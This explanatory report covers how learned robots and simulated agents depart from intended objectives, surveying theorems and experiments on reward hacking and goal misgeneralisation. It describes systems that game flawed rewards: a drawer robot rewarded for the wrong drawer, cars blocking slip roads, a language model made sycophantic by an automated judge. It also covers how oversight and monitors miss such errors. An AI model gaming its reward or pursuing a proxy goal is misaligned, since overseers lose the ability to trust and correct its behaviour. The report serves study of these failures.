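# How learned robots can depart from their specified objectives, and why people struggle to notice and correct it

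## How robots learn tasks, and what human oversight of them involves

A learned robot gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples of a task or on scores for its own attempts. Engineers build such robots because some tasks, such as folding a crumpled shirt, are very hard to write out as rules. The trained robot may skilfully do something they did not intend. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and on some attempts it smoothly opened the upper one. A trained scoring program, which rated the attempts from camera images, gave opening the wrong drawer about as high a score as opening the right one. Training on those scores made the robot open both drawers more often, in simulation and later on a physical arm. The checks that developers usually run showed no sign of trouble.

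Objective drift is any departure of a robot's actual goal from the one its designers intended, whether it arises during training or after deployment. Human oversight is the work people do to detect and correct such departures. How hard this is depends largely on how the robot acquired its behaviour.

### How training produces a policy

An engineer programs a conventional factory robot by specifying each position and condition, such as where to move, when to close the gripper and which sensor signal to wait for before lifting. If the arm goes to the wrong place, someone can look for the faulty line of code. A learned robot instead runs a policy, a trained program that turns the robot's observations into actions. The policy's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so there is no equivalent line to find.

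*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, represents an instruction-following policy as π(A | o), the probability of a series of movements A given an observation o. The observation consists of camera images, a written instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. The instruction is therefore one input among several, and the formula does not require the policy to use it and has no term for a goal.

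The most common way to set the numbers is imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs movements close to the recorded ones when given the recorded images. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who supplies such demonstrations and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The amount of training data varies widely. According to Kadam and Parsa, a two-armed system from 2023 learned fine manipulation skills from 50 demonstrations each, while π0, a general-purpose model from 2024, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

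A policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, and its small errors compound, according to *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. One slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong. Another weakness of imitation matters more for objective drift. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a technical page from the robot maker Humanoid, notes that the person giving the demonstration may act on something the robot's cameras do not show. The data then lacks the true reason for the movement, and the policy may come to rely on any visible feature that happened to accompany the movement. Such a policy appears to work perfectly in familiar scenes but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right action.

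In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task, a reward scores the result, and training makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. On real robots, supplying the reward typically takes either laborious human labelling or "brittle, handcrafted objectives", according to Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026). They built a collection of robot recordings to support an alternative, the reward model, which is a trained model that scores how well a robot carried out a task. The scoring program in the drawer case was a reward model. The large public collection that Lee and colleagues started from consists mostly of successes, so it gives reward models few failures to learn from.

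Humanoid presents reinforcement learning as the fix for policies that have learned the wrong visual cue. It may well work when the reward is accurate, but in the drawer case reinforcement learning made the wrong behaviour more frequent.

Many developers now combine the two methods. Amin and colleagues first train a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robot work. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over the controls to show how to recover from a mistake. A second model learns from all this material to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The developers use the estimates to tag each stretch of movement as better or worse than a set threshold. They train the policy on all the tagged data and have it produce movements of the better kind, then collect more attempts and repeat. On some of the hardest tasks, the procedure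 more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The π models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. To make a VLA, developers take a model trained on pictures and text from the web and train it further to produce actions. They hope that general knowledge, such as what a mug looks like, carries over to physical work. The first VLA, RT-2, appeared in 2023, and most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Kadam and Parsa's survey reports that large VLAs compute only a few times a second, so they issue a chunk of future movements at once, which the robot carries out at a much faster rate (up to 50 steps a second for π0). No person can approve movements one by one at that speed. The survey also reports that some VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard tests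 fail after small changes to the scene. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the robot has learned to do.

### Three routes to objective drift

The intended objective is what the designers want the robot to achieve. The specification is what they supply to convey it: a reward, demonstrations, instructions or rules. The behavioural objective is the goal that best explains what the trained robot does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses "intended objective" and "behavioral objective" similarly, but its intended objective is the training reward itself, because it studies cases in which the reward is correct. With robots, it is often doubtful that the reward is correct, so this report names the specification separately.

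Suppose a firm trains a robot to carry parcels from a storage rack to packing benches. The firm wants every parcel to arrive undamaged at the bench named on the order.

Suppose the firm rewards the robot for each parcel that a scanner at a bench registers. The scanner does not measure damage or check whether the same parcel has gone past before, so a robot can score well by flinging parcels onto the bench or by carrying one parcel past the scanner twice. Scoring well on a flawed reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Demonstrations can also be flawed. If the people steering the robot habitually drop parcels the last few centimetres to save time, the robot will learn to drop them.

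Suppose the firm then corrects the reward, so that the robot earns a point only for delivering an undamaged parcel to the right bench and loses one for delivering a parcel to the wrong bench. Throughout training, however, staff switched on a lamp over the bench that was due the next parcel. "Go to the bench on the order" and "go to the lit bench" produced the same journeys and the same score, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when several versions of a policy do equally well in training, which one emerges depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. If the robot has learned to follow the lamp, people may not notice until someone lights the wrong lamp. The lamp is a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that a policy relies on because it coincided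 with the right action in training. The resulting error is goal misgeneralisation, in which a robot competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though the training signal was correct.

Finally, a robot that follows its orders when it starts work may later depart from them. The supplier may send a software update that replaces the policy with one trained on other data. The firm may retrain the robot on records from its own floor, and if hurried staff have been marking misdelivered parcels as complete, the new policy will learn from those marks. The surroundings may also change, with new racks or different parcels. This last case is borderline because the policy stays the same, and the change often exposes a wrong goal that the robot has had since training. An update or retraining alters the policy itself, so people can no longer rely on the tests that the old version passed.

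A robot's own work can also change its surroundings. Shah and colleagues simulated an agent that kept learning while it chopped down trees. As it improved, it felled trees faster than they grew back, and it cleared most of its simulated worlds of trees before it learned to leave some standing. A parcel robot that became fast enough to deliver more parcels than the packers could handle would be in a similar position. When it was slower, "deliver parcels at a useful rate" and "deliver parcels as fast as possible" would have led to the same behavior.

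Diagnosing the cause matters because each cause has a different remedy. If the reward is wrong, the firm needs to rewrite it. If the reward was correct but left two goals indistinguishable, the robot needs more varied training, with lamps sometimes placed over the wrong benches. If something changes after deployment, the firm needs to test the robot again each time.

### Wrong goal or lack of skill

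"Objective" and "goal" here describe a robot's behaviour and do not imply that it has an inner wish. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise requires only that the behaviour look like a good solution to some task, not that the system have "an internal representation of a goal" or a desire to pursue one. A behavioural objective is therefore the one that best fits what the robot does, and the fit is sometimes loose. The drawer robot opened the right drawer on some attempts and the wrong drawer on others. "Open a drawer" explains this mixture better than "open the middle drawer" does, though neither explains every attempt.

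Many failures are capability failures, in which the robot cannot do the task. The parcel robot's gripper might slip, or the robot might drive up to a glass partition and stop. If it instead steers round a forklift truck and sets the parcel down gently on the wrong bench, its skills are intact but it is using them to pursue a different goal. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one simulated agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did no worse than an idle agent would have. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide and did much worse than an idle agent, because it was penalised repeatedly.

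It can be hard to tell whether a robot has departed from its specified objective or lacks the capability to meet it. A robot that delivers to the wrong bench, for example, may be unable to read the label on the order. To tell which it is, observers have to know whether the robot could do the intended task in the same setting, and they cannot learn that from watching one misdelivery.

### What oversight consists of

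Oversight can be divided into four steps: a person observes what the robot does, judges whether it is what the designers intended, intervenes if it is not, and corrects the cause. A failure at any step can leave the robot pursuing the wrong goal.

The simplest reasons people miss a robot's mistakes are that nobody is watching or that the camera shows the parcel but not its label. Mistakes can also be hard to find because the robot makes so many movements. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, which an observer has to find among 9,900 correct movements. The policy's design also affects what a supervisor can see. Some of the VLAs that Kadam and Parsa describe first produce a readable intermediate step, such as a short written subtask or a path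 drawn on the camera image, which a second model carries out. Others go straight from images to movements, so a supervisor sees only the movements.

A person can watch a robot closely and still misjudge it. A capability failure is usually obvious, such as a dropped parcel or a stalled machine, whereas a robot with a wrong goal looks as though it is working. To notice the error, the supervisor has to know which bench was right and make the effort to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment did not involve supervising robots, so the result applies only by analogy, but checking a label on a moving parcel also takes effort. Using software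 to judge the robot does not remove the problem, because a runtime monitor, which watches a robot in operation and raises an alarm when something seems wrong, may miss exactly what the drawer robot's reward model missed.

To intervene, a person needs a control that works and enough time to use it. Telling a VLA "no, the other bench" gives it another instruction, which helps only if the policy responds to instructions. A stop button that acts at a lower level of control doesn't depend on the policy's response, but someone must still reach it before the harm is done. A driverless taxi's supervisor may be in another city, providing what the industry calls remote assistance, so intervention also depends on the quality of the connection and of the view on the screen.

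Correction is the step people most easily take for granted. Carrying a misdelivered parcel to the right bench fixes that delivery but leaves the robot's policy unchanged. Changing the policy requires new training data or a new reward, and this new specification may have faults of its own. In the procedure that Amin and colleagues use, people mark attempts as successes or failures, and these marks train a model that estimates progress. The model's estimates then determine which movements the next policy learns to favour, so a wrong mark can affect the robot's behaviour some weeks later.

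### Where learned robots work in 2026

Most robots in use are still of the older kind. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single operation, such as spraying car bodies. The more adaptable ones they list include sorting robots in warehouses, four-legged inspection robots at oil refineries (in early production) and self-driving taxis in large cities. About 2,500 humanoids were shipped in 2024, and around 82,000 are projected for 2026. Many are being tested in car plants, logistics firms and households, according to n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026), a German news feature. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a commercial counterpart to the parcel robot, an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts.

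It is harder to establish how closely people watch these robots. The robots of Amin and colleagues made espresso for 13 hours continuously, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. During training, people labelled the outcome of each attempt, which is closer attention than a robot in ordinary use is likely to get. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small commentary site, examined ten videos published by robot makers. Three were labelled as showing a robot acting by itself, one was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and the site could not check the last. Such videos are much of what the public sees, but ten of them are weak evidence of how people supervise robots at work.

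## Mathematical results on why a learned objective can differ from the intended one

The parcel robot can go wrong because its reward is faulty, or because a correct reward doesn't distinguish between two goals. Researchers have proved theorems about both cases, and have also proved that a supervisor can rarely determine a robot's objective from its behaviour alone. The theorems concern simplified models with a finite number of situations and actions. Most of them show that a bad outcome can happen under stated conditions, but give little information about how often it does.

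### Value and regret

The models describe the world as a set of states. In each state the robot takes an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. The models multiply a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

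The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let F(s, a) be the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state, discounted in the same way. Then J(π) is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Several of the results below depend on value being a sum of visit counts weighted by rewards.

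Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in question. If the best policy has a value of 1 and the robot's policy has a value of 0.7, the robot's policy has a regret of 0.3. Because regret depends on the reward function used to calculate it, a policy can have zero regret under the reward the designers supplied and high regret under the one they had in mind.

### Flawed rewards

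Researchers usually call the supplied reward the proxy, and the reward that would express the designers' intention exactly the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy could make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

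J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but worsens the result. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no switch between policies in the set can raise the score while worsening the result.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is one point for each clean room, [1, 1, 1]. The designers might instead reward only the attic, [1, 0, 0], or only the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0].

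| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Proxy [1, 0, 0] ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the owner's ranking. Proxy [1, 1, 0] never reverses a true ranking. A choice with a higher proxy score includes at least one more rewarded room, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one point, so the true score cannot be lower. However, this proxy gives the same score whether or not the kitchen is cleaned, so a robot trained on it gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen. "Unhackable" therefore means only that raising the proxy score does no harm, and the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty.

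A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be hackable. If the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. A proxy can be hackable even when the things it leaves out together matter less than any single thing it includes, although Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that designers may make such omissions. With a true reward of [1.5, 1, 0.9] and a proxy of [1.5, 1, 0], the omitted kitchen matters least, yet the proxy ranks the attic alone (truly worth 1.5) above the bedroom and kitchen together (truly worth 1.9).

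So far the robot either cleans a room or does not, but a learned policy generally outputs probabilities, which remove the protection that [1, 1, 0] gave. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on six days in ten, while another cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day. The first robot has a higher proxy score (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. When the set contains all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may give any probabilities to their actions, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Because value is a weighted sum of visit counts, each reward function has a direction in the space of visit counts along which value rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some moves raise one and lower the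 other, and a policy with adjustable probabilities can always make a small move of that kind. The result also holds when the set is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. A finite list of policies, however, may contain no two that differ in this way. For any finite list in which at least two policies behave differently, they proved that some informative unhackable proxy exists besides the true ranking.

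The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, although no training run on dishes would find that policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that designers have in mind when they choose a reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

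In a traffic simulation, for example, researchers trained a few self-driving cars to raise average speed, which goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The cars learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars behind the blockage never arrived. The true reward, minus the total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

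They also proved a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how differently the trained policy distributes its time over states and actions. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 6.25, the penalty is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, and the true reward must have risen by at least 0.625. If χ² is 16 instead, the penalty is 2.4 and the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. Training that penalised this divergence raised the traffic reward to about −1,150, better than the base policy. For a robot, a policy trained on demonstrations would be a natural base, but keeping each movement close to the demonstrated one would not be enough, because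 small changes can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The method's main weakness is that designers can't compute r without writing down the true reward, which they have not managed to do, though they can estimate r if people judge a sample of cases.

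### Learned rewards

Developers usually test a reward model on new examples of the same kind it learned from. Those examples show how robots behaved before they were trained with the reward model, and that training changes their behaviour.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded deliveries and gets 990 right, so it looks 99% accurate. In the other ten, the robot flung the parcel, and the model scored these slightly higher than careful placing. A robot trained on the model's scores will shift towards flinging, because it scores highest, until the model is wrong about most of what the robot does.

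Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound that separates the two things at work here. Their subject is language models, but the argument applies to any system that produces outputs with certain probabilities. On the simplifying assumption that training shifts probability towards high-scoring outputs by a fixed exponential rule,

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × V.

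V is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled examples, and β is the strength of the training. The coverage factor, C, is the largest ratio between how often a policy produces some output and how often that output appears among the labelled examples, taken over policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two. Regret here includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If flinging makes up 1% of the labelled deliveries and half of the trained robot's deliveries, C is at least 50. With C = 50, β = 2 and V = 0.01, the bound on regret is 0.5. Because C can be arbitrarily large, developers who report only a low V have not shown that the bound is low.

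Constructed cases can show that training will go wrong, which an upper bound cannot do. In one case from the same paper, the starting model produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of some positive number g, and good outputs get 0 under both. The mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is ε(1 + g)², or 0.0225 for ε = 0.01 and g = 0.5. As training on the learned reward strengthens, the model comes to produce almost only bad outputs.

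More data of the same kind does not always help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies reward models fitted to people's choices between pairs of options. It proves that the fitted reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate, if errors are weighted by how well the data cover each kind of difference between options. It also constructs a problem with four options in which a policy that picks the option with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains such failures. An option that the data hardly cover can look good by luck, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will tend to choose it, even over an option with a long record of good results.

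Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which scores each option at the low end of the range that the data allow. In their four-option problem, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Pessimism requires data that cover good behaviour well. It discourages a robot from exploiting gaps in the data, but also from using a better method that nobody has recorded.

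Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose more carefully which outputs people should label. In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and an automated judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially gave wrong answers 3.1% of the time, and optimising it for the judge's reward raised this to 37.7%. When they corrected the judge with 256 labels on the model's usual answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. When they drew the 256 answers from a distribution that favours answers the model might give after training, the error rate fell to 2.1%. They computed the effect of training exactly, on questions with only two possible answers, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what a robot would do. Labels on robot data may well miss errors in the same way, since the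 recordings that Lee and colleagues started from contain few failures.

### Correct rewards

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but training seldom includes situations where the intended goal and another goal call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models each situation a robot may face as a level. For the parcel robot, a level might be one warehouse layout with one order and one lit lamp. "Proxy" has a different meaning in this paper. A proxy goal is one that nobody supplied, such as "follow the lamp", but that leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. The paper calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can yield much less reward than pursuing the true goal.

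Suppose the wrong lamp is lit in 1% of training levels. The lamp-following policy loses 1, the whole value of a delivery, in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is 0.01. Real training does not find the best policy, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average is within 0.02 of the best. The lamp-following policy meets this criterion. If the criterion is instead that a policy's regret must be at most 0.02 even in the level it handles worst, the lamp-following policy fails, because its worst-case regret is 1.

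Their theorems generalise both halves of this example. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best total there, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, then at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If distinguishing levels make up a share b of deployment, that policy falls more than b × C short of the best on average. The lamp follower would lose 0.9 on average in a warehouse where the lamp was wrong for 90% of orders.

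The other theorem concerns minimax regret, which means minimizing worst-case regret. Any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret falls at most ε short of optimal after deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every one. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of them.

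The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in robotics. First, the policy must observe the level. A robot whose camera cannot see the order label may be unable to act optimally in every level, and the paper proves only a weaker bound in that case. Second, training must be able to include the distinguishing levels, which in practice requires a good simulator or staff who set up odd situations. The guarantee does not extend to levels outside the training set. Third, the reward must be correct in those unusual levels, which is difficult to achieve with a reward model. With the one that scored the drawer robot, for example, more training on wrong-drawer cases would not have corrected the mistake.

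Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one set of mazes, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which usually lay in the top-left corner. In a second set, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained mice on none and on only distinguishing mazes. They tested the trained mice only on distinguishing mazes.

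Mice trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of those mazes had the cheese away from the corner. The threshold was about the same for keys and chests, and about 1% for the dish. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game. The share needed therefore varies with the task, and a few per cent may not be enough.

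The regret-based methods add a program that estimates how far the mouse falls short of the best possible score in each maze, stores the mazes with the largest shortfall and trains the mouse on those. When 1% of mazes distinguished going for the cheese from going to the corner, every version taught the mouse to go for the cheese. The strongest version, which could also edit mazes and used the exact best score for each one, taught the intended goal in all three tasks at every non-zero share of distinguishing cases tested.

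The method's failures are at least as informative for robotics. Outside a toy maze, nobody knows the exact best score, so the program has to estimate it, for instance from the mouse's best result so far in that maze. In the keys-and-chests task, the mouse rarely happened to do well in the distinguishing mazes, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and selected those mazes too rarely. The editing version did worse than ordinary training. When the training set contained no distinguishing mazes, the program could not find any unless its edits could create them. Someone applying the method to a warehouse robot would have to anticipate that lamps might matter, or use a tool that varies the warehouse widely enough to move them.

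### Reading an objective from behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines how much an observer can learn about a robot's reward function by watching what it does. Even unlimited data can only narrow the reward function down to a family of candidates, which can be large.

Some reward functions in the family differ without changing which policies are best. Doubling every reward has this property. Designers can also assign each state a number Φ, such as closeness to the right bench, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a whole journey these additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(starting state), which is the same whatever the robot does. A robot rewarded only for delivery therefore has the same best policies as one also rewarded for progress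 in this way.

Other differences are dangerous because they stay hidden until conditions change. The reward in states that an optimal robot never enters could be almost anything, as long as it would not make entering them worthwhile. When outcomes depend on chance, a lower reward for one outcome can also be offset by a higher reward for another. For example, suppose one parcel in ten slides off a sloping bench. A robot that earns 1 when the parcel stays and 0 when it slides averages 0.9 per parcel, as does a robot that earns 0 when it stays and 9 when it slides. Both would use the bench equally readily, so watching them would not reveal the difference. If a steeper bench lost half the parcels, the first robot would average 0.5 and the second 4.5, and the second would go out of its way to use the bench.

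Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, and someone infers it from behaviour in one environment and uses it in another. Wherever an action has different effects in the two environments, the inferred reward for that action could be anything. A simulator and a real workshop differ in this way. The ambiguity usually does no harm if the environment stays the same and the aim is only to find a policy that works there.

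Someone who watches the parcel robot only when the lamps are right cannot tell whether it follows the order or the light, even after another 10,000 journeys. A single journey with a wrong lamp can distinguish between the two explanations. More generally, varying the conditions helps, and the paper's results also favour combining data from several environments. But an observer has to think of the lamp before testing it, and ruling out one alternative still leaves the other possible explanations.

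The mathematics also assumes that behaviour is optimal for some reward or departs from the optimum by a known formula. An observer usually does not know that either is true. For example, nobody has written a formula for how a robot that misreads smudged labels departs from the optimum. A trained policy may also not maximise any simple reward, in which case a reward that fits its past behaviour may not fit what it does in new conditions.

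### How often the bad cases occur

A proof that a bad policy exists does not show that training will find it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) made one of the few attempts to measure how often optimising a proxy reward ends up lowering the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds of several types, such as grids and trees, and drew pairs of rewards at random. They treated one reward in each pair as the true one and blended it with the other in ten different proportions to produce proxies at different distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

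They also explain the pattern geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, which may take it away from the best policy under the true reward. This becomes less likely as the angle shrinks and more likely as optimisation continues.

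The same geometry gives a rule for stopping in time, provided the designers can set an upper limit on the angle. In the experiments, the rule prevented every such fall. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the size and type of world, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the limit might start to fall. If the designers set the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

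The 19.3% is not an estimate for robots, because it counts any fall, however slight, and depends on the mixture of worlds and proxies. Real designers also do not choose rewards at random. They correct the mistakes they can see, which may leave the ones that are hard to notice. Hand-built tests give higher rates (5 of 9 settings in one earlier study that Skalse and colleagues cite), but the researchers built those proxies to study hacking. The paper on hackability acknowledges that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that finding out what makes hacking likely or severe will take extensive experiments.

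## Experiments with simulated agents that pursue the wrong goal

The theorems show that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal, and experiments with simulated agents show that this sometimes happens. A simulated agent is a policy that acts in a computer game or an artificial maze. Researchers can train dozens of these agents cheaply, then move a single object to test competing explanations of their behaviour.

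### Early cases

Researchers first focused on flawed rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists several early examples. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. In a hide-and-seek game with no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

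For some years, no experiment supported the idea that a correct reward could also produce a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trace the idea to online discussions from 2016 onwards, many of which concerned networks that learn to run their own internal search for ways to reach an objective. Langosco and colleagues did not require this internal search, only that an agent act as though it had a different goal. They published the first demonstrations in 2022 and took the ideas for two of them from forum posts.

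### A coin, a gem and some keys

An agent with a wrong goal and an agent that breaks down both earn little reward in a new environment. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues borrow a test that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The first treats the policy as an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, and the second treats it as a "device", a fixed rule d that links each observation to an action.

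p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × w(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × w(d), summed over rules d

The weights w represent how plausible each reward function or rule was before anyone watched the policy. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation indicates which reward function best explains the behaviour.

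They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where each candidate goal was to reach one square. After the goal had moved, a path that led straight to its old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random, and followed a memorised route only if it happened to meet it, had a probability of about 0.07. A program generated these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the check covers only clear-cut cases with a complete list of possible goals. The researchers acknowledge that such a list is hard to write for a complex world and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible. For their trained agents, they proposed a likely goal and looked for behaviour that would confirm it.

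Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new places, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Most practical tasks meet both conditions. The researchers expect the biases of the network and the learning method to favour goals that are simpler, or that the agent achieves more often along the way.

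A well-known test uses the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

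An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, since the coin may lie on its path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who saw only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin but was not very good at reaching it.

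Ignoring the coin is compatible with more than one goal, such as moving right or reaching the end wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Their training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Someone who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would therefore have got it wrong.

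In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Reaching the yellow object and reaching the line had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had the wrong goal only if its designers wanted it to reach lines. A third agent learned to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

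### An agent that follows a bad guide

Agents can also learn wrong goals that nobody designed them to have. Shah and colleagues found this in an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from those around it. The agent visits coloured spheres in order by following an expert. In training, the expert always took the right route and sometimes disappeared partway, so the agent had to remember the order. The agent was also trained to predict the expert's position, but its reward depended only on its own visits to the spheres, not on following the expert.

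The agent kept following a bad guide even though its inputs included its past reward, which was enough to detect the mistake. It presumably did so because the guide had never been wrong in training. Telling a robot that it has made a mistake may therefore have no effect unless it has been trained to respond.

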